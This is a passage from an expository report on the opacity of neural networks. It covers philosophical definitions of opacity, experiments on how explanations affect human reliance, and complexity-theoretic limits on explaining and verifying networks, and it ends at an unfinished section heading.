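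Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed this kind of reply into a theory called computational reliabilism. They wrote it for computer simulations, and Durán later applied it to medical AI. On their view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She does not have to know how each step contributed to the result, but she does need grounds for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek name four:

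- tests that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- a history of successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

The pneumonia network would have done well on some of these. It was accurate on new patients from the same hospitals. If it had learned the asthma rule, other models agreed with it, but only because they had all learned from the same records. A history of use might eventually have revealed the error, after patients had died. Experts did catch the error, but in another model, whose rules they could read.

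A reliabilist can answer that the network was never reliable for deciding whom to send home, because nobody had tested it for that. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the user still has to judge whether her own case falls within the range of conditions where the network is reliable. That is easier to judge for aspirin, because a drug trial gives people the drug and records what happens to them. The corresponding trial for the pneumonia network would have used its predictions to decide which patients to send home. An ethics committee would have refused such a trial if it knew about the asthma rule, but might have approved it if it saw only the network's excellent score.

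Duede accepts that high accuracy on new data strongly supports a network's outputs if the data come from the same source as the training data. But he thinks this support usually falls short of what most scientific disciplines require. Knowing the network's mechanism can help, because it suggests which changes in conditions would matter. A doctor who knows that a network relies on rulers can predict that it will fail at a clinic that doesn't use them, before it is used there.

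The philosopher Eric Schliesser also argues that opacity hampers learning from failures. When investigators find the broken part that brought down an aeroplane, airlines can inspect the same part in every other aeroplane of that type. When an unexplained network misdiagnoses a patient, its developers can retrain it on similar patients until it gets them right, but they cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or only hidden it, or which other patients it affects. This risk is real, because the unlearning methods also used retraining to remove unwanted answers, and in many cases the networks stopped giving those answers on the exam but the knowledge behind them remained.

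### Answers that someone can check another way

Opacity does much less harm when the output is only a suggestion. Duede relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they establish whether the ideas are true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to know how the dream worked if the experiment succeeds. Duede argues that scientists often use neural networks in the same way.

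His clearest example concerns knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. A knot has geometric properties, such as a volume, and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed at a formula. They constructed awkward knots that broke the formula, corrected it, and proved that every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots satisfies

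|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^−3

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is another geometric measurement and c is a constant. In words, the slope is close to twice the signature, and the knot's geometry limits the difference between them. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the network had reached its 78 per cent through some quirk of the data.

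Duede's other example is earthquake aftershocks. The best available theory predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.583, while a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all neglected by the theory, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that a theory revised to include these quantities must be judged on its own merits, so nobody needs to know whether the network represents them. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One Neuron versus Deep Learning in Aftershock Prediction*, later obtained the same 0.85 from a logistic regression with two parameters, where the network had more than 13,000. This supports Duede's claim that researchers didn't need to understand the network's internals. It also illustrates underdetermination, since nobody could tell from the network's score that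 such a simple formula would do as well.

Duede and Davey borrow an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who imagined a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody else can follow. If the genius has always been right, we have good reason to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey deny that this gives us mathematical knowledge. They take the same view of a neural network with a perfect record. Their solution is to have the network write a proof and pass it to a proof-checker, an ordinary program that checks each step by rules people understand. The network can then be completely opaque, and the proof too long for any human to read, because the justification comes from the checker. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

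Few outputs come with anything like a proof. A biopsy can check a diagnosis of melanoma, but doctors use the network partly to decide which moles don't need one. If it wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, nobody takes a sample, and the mistake may not be discovered for years. We can wait a week to see whether a weather forecast was right, but a decision to send a patient home has to be right when it's made. Duede limits his argument to discovery. He thinks that when a high-stakes decision is based on a network's output, being unable to explain that output can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified.

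### Do explanations help the people who use models?

If opacity leaves users uncertain, one might expect explanations to help them notice a model's mistakes. Experiments give this only limited support.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added up amounts for either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment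 with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

The formula explained the whole model correctly, so opacity cannot account for the mistakes that participants missed. The pneumonia researchers did find an error by reading a rule, but they were experts examining a model before anyone used it, while the participants were pricing New York apartments one after another. Reading a model may therefore help the people who approve it more than those who work with it every day.

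Expertise does not always help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient was obese. Some clinicians also saw the X-ray with the regions that had influenced the model highlighted. These regions often had nothing to do with the disease, yet accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

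Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the suggested route much quicker than solving the maze themselves.

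Language models can explain their answers, but these explanations may have little to do with how they reached them. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people judge accuracy better, but it didn't show them how the model had produced its answers.

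In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions and a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model supplied sources. A source gives the reader another way to check whether the answer is true, although, like the explanation, it reveals nothing about the network.

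## What would it mean for a network to be opaque in principle?

A network is opaque in principle if some reasoner could never understand it, however long they worked. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies the reasoner, because a person with a pencil can work out less than a research institute with a data centre, and both can work out less than an ideal computer. Philosophers who call networks or simulations "essentially" opaque usually mean opaque to humans, but they do not always say what help those humans may use.

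### Opaque to whom, and when?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote the most influential definitions of opacity in 2009, with computer simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X cannot know all of those elements, "given the nature of X". X can be anyone or anything that can know things, such as a person, a team or perhaps a machine.

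Ordinary opacity depends on both the agent and the time. The two-neuron network, for example, stopped being opaque to a reader once they recognised "exclusive or". Essential opacity depends on the agent but not on the time, because an agent's nature is not supposed to change, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Suppose that knowing a calculation means knowing each of its trillion steps. A person who checked one step a second would need almost 32,000 years, so the calculation is essentially opaque to people, although a computer could do it in minutes. For Humphreys, "in principle" therefore means "given what this agent is like" rather than "for anyone".

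A process can also be essentially opaque to an agent who could check any single step of it. A person could check any one of the trillion steps, but not all of them.

San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, although the definitions make it look like a yes-or-no matter. An agent can know more about a process this year than last year, and one process can be harder to know than another. Essential opacity sets a floor, so an agent can reduce the opacity to a level fixed by her nature but no further. His example is a swinging pendulum, whose angle θ obeys the equation

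d²θ/dt² + (g/L)·sin θ = 0

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. San Pedro treats large swings as a problem for computer simulation. But for small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, they differ by less than 0.2 per cent. Replacing one with the other gives an equation that a student can solve by hand:

θ(t) = θ0·cos(√(g/L)·t)

San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce a simulation's opacity and sometimes eliminate it, though he allows that it may only move the opacity into the expert's methods. The student has also understood a different equation, one that fails for large swings. Similarly, the two-parameter formula that matched the aftershock network's score did not explain how the network made its predictions. Still, the pendulum illustrates how much opacity depends on what an agent knows. Mathematicians can solve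 the original equation exactly for large swings too, using elliptic functions, so it is less opaque to them than to the student.

### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant. The objection applies to networks as well as simulations. If the elements are a network's layers, there may be only a hundred or so, and an engineer can easily know something about each. If they are individual multiplications, nobody can know them all, but probably not all of them matter. Whether the network counts as opaque would then depend on how finely we divide it.

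Like Creel, Beisbart thinks someone could follow every step of a computation without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation but may still not know what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. So he proposes a broader definition, in which a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise.

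Understanding, in this sense, includes the ability to reason about variations. One climate model predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood why could work out how a different treatment of clouds would change that figure, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres. She could also rerun the model, but Beisbart replies that this takes too much computing time to make the model easy to understand. His reply is weaker for neural networks, because rerunning one on a changed input often takes less than a second. Still, someone who has to run the network for every new case can hardly claim to understand it. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer could together count as a single agent, in which case the computer's abilities would count towards that agent's understanding.

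He defines opacity by how difficult a system is to understand, because nobody could ever overcome opacity if it meant that understanding was impossible. So a network that is opaque in his sense may not stay opaque. He also mentions Newman, who was more optimistic and suggested in 2016 that the opacity of simulations is not essential and that good software construction can avoid it. Newman's suggestion is harder to apply to neural networks, since no programmer writes the rules that a network learns. Developers can train a more readable kind of model instead, as the pneumonia researchers did, but that doesn't explain the networks that already exist.

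### Does size make a network opaque?

Søgaard asks which features of neural networks make them opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when human experts cannot say, "upon inspection", why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, upon inspection, how in general its parameters came from its training data.

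Søgaard tests five properties of neural networks by adding each one to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that assigns 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 to red boxes and blue cylinders. The tree is nonlinear, meaning that it does not just add up separate contributions from colour and shape, but anyone can follow it. So nonlinearity alone cannot make a model opaque.

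| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a great many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It calculates with continuous quantities, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
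| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order of the data cannot affect the result |

To show the effect of size, he imagines a simple model that judges film reviews by their words. For a short review, we can say that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As reviews get longer, eventually too many words matter for a person to keep in mind, even though each contributes separately.

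Size alone can't make a model opaque. A model that averages a million numbers has a million weights, each equal to one millionth, but the word "average" explains it completely. Søgaard must also assume that the weights have no short summary. He partly recognises this. He notes that a large model would be easier to explain if a few variables largely determined its output, but replies that many problems have no such solution. He also admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

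The words "upon inspection" limit the result too. They leave out experiments on a network, such as those on unlearning. A network can therefore be inference-opaque even if people with the right instruments could explain it. Søgaard himself suggests approximating the network with a smaller model, chosen to minimise

Σ ℓ(yᵃ, yᵒ) + λ·‖θᵃ‖₀

The first term adds up the differences between the small model's outputs, yᵃ, and the original's, yᵒ. The second counts the small model's nonzero parameters, and λ sets how much we care about keeping it small. A smaller model is easier to understand but tends to be less faithful to the original. Existing methods can remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network that started with a million.

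### What the network learned and how it learned it

Florian Boge, whom Søgaard discusses, draws a similar distinction between how-opacity, which concerns the way training changes a network in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns "what was learned". Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks. Søgaard doubts this if what-opacity means the same as inference-opacity, because researchers say much the same about other large models that learn from data.

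Humphreys later turned from the steps of a computation to what its parts represent. In a 2017 definition that Beisbart quotes, Alvarado and Humphreys count a representation as opaque if it is not "open to explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains why Humphreys thought this applied to deep networks. Their representations are implicit, so people have to infer what an activation refers to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, since many neurons help represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many. Humphreys suggested that some representations may concern aspects of the world that humans are "perhaps not even able to interpret".

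These observations support different conclusions. If nobody knows how to make an inference, the science is unfinished. An aspect of the world that people could never interpret would show a limit of human minds. Distributed representations are poor evidence of such a limit, because a network could spread a familiar fact over a thousand neurons. Ratti replies to Humphreys that opacity obstructs only some scientific goals. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer cannot learn it from an opaque model, but if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the model's answers against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti's argument implies that opacity is less harmful, but it does not settle whether anyone could remove it.

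Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, conclude that learning opacity is "not a matter of lack of access or cognitive limitation", and that some of its sources "may be irreducible". By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and how those changes affect learning, such as how quickly a network learns or whether it learns at all. They point out that researchers can have the code, the data and every intermediate weight and still not understand the process. Søgaard, by contrast, thinks that a complete record of a network's training would make its history accessible.

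They trace it to properties that training shares with complex natural systems. Each weight's next change can depend on the current values of all the other weights, which are changing too. The result also depends on the starting weights and the training data. In one study they cite, a network learned with one method of choosing random starting weights but failed to learn with another that differed in a single setting. In another study, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

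Sensitivity makes a process hard to predict, but it does not always make it hard to understand. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a rule from population biology, which in one version is

xₙ₊₁ = 4·xₙ·(1 − xₙ)

Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.530, but starting from 0.52 it is about 0.996. Yet mathematicians have an exact formula for every value:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ·arcsin √x₀)

The formula also explains the sensitivity, since each step doubles any small difference in the angle. Nobody has a similar formula for the training of a large network, and there may not be one, but sensitivity alone cannot show that. Stein and Raidl's other evidence is that even experts often fail to anticipate the effects of a change, which only shows the limits of what experts can predict now. They think that studying training at a coarser level, without following every weight, might be a promising way to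 understand it.

### Five grades of opacity

Words like "essential" and "irreducible" can describe very different obstacles. The five grades below separate these obstacles by what it would take to overcome them. The ordering is new to this report. A feasible reasoner is any person or machine that works in polynomial time.

| Grade | Meaning | What would show that a network falls there |
|---|---|---|
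| Not yet understood | People could explain the network with methods they have or can develop, but nobody has done so | Someone later finds an explanation, and it passes tests |
| Beyond unaided people | People can explain it only with computers, instruments or other helpers | An explanation succeeds, but nobody could have found or checked it by hand |
| Beyond people even with instruments and helpers | Another reasoner could understand it, but people could not | A machine uses an explanation to predict the network's behaviour, and people cannot learn to use it despite the best teaching and tools |
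| Beyond every feasible reasoner | No person or machine could find the explanation in a feasible time | A proof shows that the problem is too hard in general, and there is evidence that this network is one of the hard cases |
| No single fact to know | Several conflicting explanations are equally right | Rival explanations fit every weight, run and experiment but still contradict each other |

A network that nobody has explained could belong to any of the five grades. A successful explanation is more informative. By restoring a few dozen neurons, the unlearning researchers explained part of a model's behaviour that nobody could have explained by reading the weights. People could therefore understand that part, but only with instruments.

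Humphreys's definition of essential opacity does not distinguish these two grades, because it does not specify whether an agent's nature includes her tools. Every sufficiently long calculation is essentially opaque to a person working alone, but far fewer are essentially opaque to a person with a computer.

It would be hard to show that people could not understand a network even with instruments and helpers. If people failed to learn a machine's explanation of the network, the teaching might have been bad, or the machine might have had no real explanation to teach. Showing that no feasible reasoner could understand the network would require a mathematical proof, and a theorem about the hardest networks of a certain type might not apply to the ones that training produces.

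The last grade differs from the others because more time or intelligence would not help. If two conflicting explanations are equally right, no further discovery would decide between them. "Exclusive or" and the tent-shaped curve are not an example of such a conflict, since they agree on all four inputs that "exclusive or" covers.

A network can also have different grades of opacity for different questions. Anyone with a computer can find out what a network outputs for a particular photograph, but there may be no feasible reasoner that could determine whether any prompt would make a language model reveal a certain credit card number.

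### Must advanced AI be incomprehensible?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never be able to explain some decisions of a superintelligent AI, "even in principle". Unexplainability, as he defines it, means that no explanation of certain decisions can be both "100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that people can understand AI systems for narrow tasks such as noughts and crosses.

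Yampolskiy begins with a network that uses a hundred facts about a person to approve or refuse a loan. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. An explanation that lists all hundred, together with the network's weights, is a copy of the network and helps nobody. But a short explanation can also be accurate. Suppose that 99 of the facts are debts, the other is annual income, and the network approves anyone whose debts total less than their income. That rule uses all hundred facts and explains every decision exactly. Yampolskiy's definitions concern only "certain decisions", but by the end he claims that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". The tent-shaped curve is an accurate and understandable explanation of the two-neuron network.

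Yampolskiy argues that some decisions have no simpler explanation by comparing explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. This limit applies to machines as much as to people. But the strings that can't be shortened look random, and training does not produce weights at random. An explanation can also leave a lot out. Yampolskiy says it must keep all the information relevant to the decision, but his argument requires it to keep everything in the model and the data, including details such as which of ten interchangeable neurons comes first.

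People may be able to understand a network even when it has no short exact description. If a network had memorised a million random telephone numbers, no short rule would reproduce its answers, but we would know how it worked if we knew that it had memorised them and how it looked them up. The compression argument establishes that some possible networks have exact descriptions too long for an unaided person to give, but not that people with instruments could not understand those networks.

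Yampolskiy next argues that a superintelligent AI would be too much more intelligent than us to explain itself to us. He compares this to explaining quantum physics to a small child, and suggests that people could not grasp any concept that required an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ ranks people against each other and does not measure how much intelligence a concept requires. He also contrasts human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine that could hold a trillion. This is good evidence of what people cannot do unaided, but people use writing and computers partly to get around that limit. Yampolskiy concedes that people and superintelligent machines are in the same class of computing device "theoretically, given infinite time". If so, they differ in time and memory, and he would have to show that no tools or helpers could make up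 for the difference.

His final argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, has true statements that cannot be proved within it. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But if a network gives a certain output for a certain input, that fact can always be proved, because the calculation is finite and a record of it is a proof.

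A claim about infinitely many cases, such as that a strategy will never fail, might have no proof. Yampolskiy connects explanation to proof by describing an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. In his example, a chess program explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. This proves that the sacrifice was a good move, but the program could have chosen it for another reason or by luck. Yampolskiy admits that his matching of decisions to mathematical statements may not preserve what the decisions mean. If we matched the books in a library to mathematical statements in the same way, some books would correspond to statements that nobody can prove, but those books would be no harder to understand.

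## Do theorems put some networks beyond every feasible reasoner?

No theorem puts any particular trained network beyond every feasible reasoner. But computer scientists have proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, no fast method can answer certain questions for every network. Unlike Gödel's theorem, these results are about networks themselves. How much they matter in practice depends on whether training tends to produce the hard cases.

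### Impossible or only expensive?

Some questions about computer programs have no general solution. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print a certain credit card number. We could take any program, hide its output, and add a final instruction to print the number. The altered program would print the number exactly when the original stops, so the checker would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

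Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The proofs depend on programs that might run forever, but a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps. If the inputs are bounded, as with photographs of a fixed size, there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle try them all.

A language model is more like an ordinary program, because it reads its own output as it writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites proofs that some idealised transformers can carry out any computation if they can write without limit. Real models read only a limited amount of text at a time. A model that reads only the last 1,000 tokens, with the randomness turned off, must either stop or return to an earlier state within about 10^5000 steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever, so an observer who could watch that many steps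 could find out everything it will ever write.

For networks made of ReLUs, a finite check can even cover infinitely many inputs. Call a ReLU on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are on, the rest is simple algebra. Here is a proof that the "exclusive or" network never outputs more than 1, where s is the sum of its inputs:

- If both neurons are off, the output is 0.
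- If only h1 is on, s is between 0 and 1, and the output is s.
- If both are on, s is at least 1, and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is at most 1.
- h2 cannot be on by itself, because s would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.

Two neurons give four cases, but 300 neurons give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, and the relevant theorems concern how quickly that amount must grow.

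### Checking a reason

Suppose a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the majority value. Given (1, 1, 0), it outputs 1. The first two inputs are a sufficient reason for this output, because it stays 1 whatever the third input is. The first input alone is not a sufficient reason, since (1, 0, 0) gives 0.

Checking the reason took two runs of the network, one for each value of the third input. Suppose instead that a network has 100 binary inputs and someone proposes a reason that fixes ten of them. The other 90 can take 2^90 combinations, or about 1.2 × 10^27. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need about 39 billion years to try them all. Finding the smallest sufficient reason by brute force would take far longer, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs out of 100.

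There may be a quicker way. If the network takes a majority vote of its 100 inputs, and the ten fixed inputs are all 1, we only need to set the other 90 to 0. The output is then 0, so the ten inputs are not a sufficient reason. Complexity theorists ask whether some shortcut works for every network.

A problem belongs to the class NP if someone can check a proposed solution quickly, as with a sudoku. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, the standard that defines a feasible reasoner. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including scheduling and packing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results for networks depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, or on similar ones.

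### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

An apparently simple question about a ReLU network is whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. The credit card question has this form. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general question is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to dinner, subject to rules such as "invite at least one of Ann, Bob and Cat". Let a, b and c be 1 for each person who is invited and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can check the rule:

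y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The value of y is 0 if the host invites none of the three, and exactly 1 if the host invites one, two or all three. For a rule that mentions leaving Ann out, the network uses 1 − a in place of a. A last neuron adds up the results for all the rules, so with 500 rules the total reaches 500 only if the guest list satisfies every one of them.

Some input therefore makes this network output 500 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete, so a fast method for answering such questions about every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

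The person who built this network would understand it completely. Each neuron in the middle checks one rule, and the last neuron counts how many rules the guest list satisfies. But that person might have no feasible way to find out whether the network can output 500. A question about a network can therefore be intractable even when the network's mechanism isn't opaque.

### Are simpler models easier to explain?

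People generally consider decision trees and linear models easier to interpret than neural networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested this belief by comparing how hard it is to answer the same questions about different models. Their example is a journal that uses machine learning to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as having more than ten pages and a small font.

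They compared three types of model with binary inputs. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. Multilayer networks have ReLUs between the input and the output.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
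| Are these inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

When checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete, one counterexample is enough to refute the reason, but confirming it may require ruling out every possible counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because they require both finding a reason and confirming it. #P-complete problems require counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

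The majority network shows why perceptrons are often easier. Each input always pushes a perceptron's total in the same direction, so we know the worst value for every input that the reason leaves open. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, turning on the first input of the "exclusive or" network raises the output if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on.

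Barceló and colleagues conclude that the usual belief about neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. They also give some support to the idea that deeper networks are harder to interpret. If a further unproved assumption holds, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

But the table also gives reason to doubt that a model is incomprehensible just because a question about it is hard to compute. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, which people can read from top to bottom. Exact counting is hard for a perceptron, one of the simplest models. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers connect with human understanding.

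Accepting a reason that works in most cases, instead of all, may make the problem harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier result that, for models written as a certain kind of logical formula, finding such a reason is at least as hard as a class of problems that combine searching with counting. Roughly checking a proposed reason is easy, though. If we fix the ten inputs and choose the other 90 at random, 10,000 runs will usually give the share of unchanged outputs to within about one percentage point, although they would probably miss a very rare exception.

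### The search for circuits

A sufficient reason concerns a network's inputs, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits inside the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard it is to find such circuits in multilayer networks. One problem it covers is finding a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input.

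We can test such a circuit by running the network once with the other neurons removed, but finding it is harder. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3.4 × 10^41 sets of 20, and finding the right set is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every network. If the circuit must match the network on every input, even testing one candidate may take an infeasible number of runs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many such problems remain hard when researchers restrict the network's depth or accept an approximate answer.

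They also find some easy problems, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which preserves the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. In a network of 1,000 neurons, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove the first 500. If the output stays the same, she removes the next 250, and if it changes, she puts 250 back. She keeps halving the number until she finds a point where removing one more neuron changes the output, which takes about ten runs. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, so it is a much weaker explanation than the smallest circuit would be.

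These theorems rule out fast general methods for finding some ideal explanations, but not for finding less demanding ones. A researcher rarely needs the smallest circuit, and one with 25 neurons may be as informative as one with 20. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a different goal, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Explanations that leave out the answer

An explanation can also fail by discarding information the user needs. Feature attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to an output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between that output and the average output for a set of comparison cases.

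Suppose a bank's model uses only income. It gives one applicant a 60 per cent chance of approval, and the average for the comparison cases is 50 per cent. Completeness requires income's score to be +10 points. Because that score depends only on the 60 and the 50, the applicant can't infer from it that earning slightly more would help. The score would be the same even if a slightly higher income lowered the applicant's chance.

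Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. They consider methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate contributions, each input gets the score it would get by itself. For almost any behaviour near the applicant and any score, a moderately flexible type of model includes one with both. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin flip at guessing whether more income would help. In their notation, any test based on the scores satisfies

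specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the user is testing whether an input matters, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of noticing when it does, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of noticing when it does not. A coin flip achieves 50 per cent for both. A user can raise one only by lowering the other. For instance, always answering that the input matters raises sensitivity to 100 per cent but lowers specificity to zero.

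This result is about the worst case, so the scores could be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used the scores to predict the effects of changing an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the applicant's income, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

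*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for separate inputs can fail even for very simple functions, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of inputs. The "exclusive or" network shows why groups help. When both inputs are on, the output is 0, which is 1/2 below the average over all four binary inputs. SHAP divides this difference equally, giving each input a score of −1/4. Switching off one input raises the output, but switching off both leaves it at 0, even though the two negative scores might suggest that it would rise.

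None of this puts a network beyond a feasible reasoner. The limit applies to someone who has only the scores, and no amount of time or intelligence would recover what the scores leave out. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it with a higher income, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing.

### Computation without shortcuts

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has suggested a more general obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find out its result in far fewer steps than the process itself takes. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which produces rows of ones and zeros. Each new digit is the "exclusive or" of two things: the digit above and to the left, and whether there is a 1 directly above or above and to the right. Starting from a single 1 surrounded by zeros,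 the first four rows are

1

111

11001

1101111

The middle digits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and they continue without any obvious pattern. The values from the population biology rule also look patternless, but its exact formula gives the millionth value directly. Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no such shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling how much computation its middle digits require.

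Some computations have no large shortcuts. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, which would be false if every long computation could be replaced by a short one. Wolfram conjectures that training a neural network puts together whatever pieces of computation happen to work, so there will often be no simple account of why the finished network succeeds. No theorem establishes this for trained networks.

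Even if the conjecture is true, it may not prevent much understanding. A forward pass is usually quick, so someone who wants to know one output can run the network. Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems contain "pockets" where shortcuts exist. In Rule 30, every row after the first begins with two ones, and people can prove this from the rule without calculating the rows. A network might similarly contain mechanisms that people can explain, even if other parts have no short description.

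### Are trained networks the hard cases?

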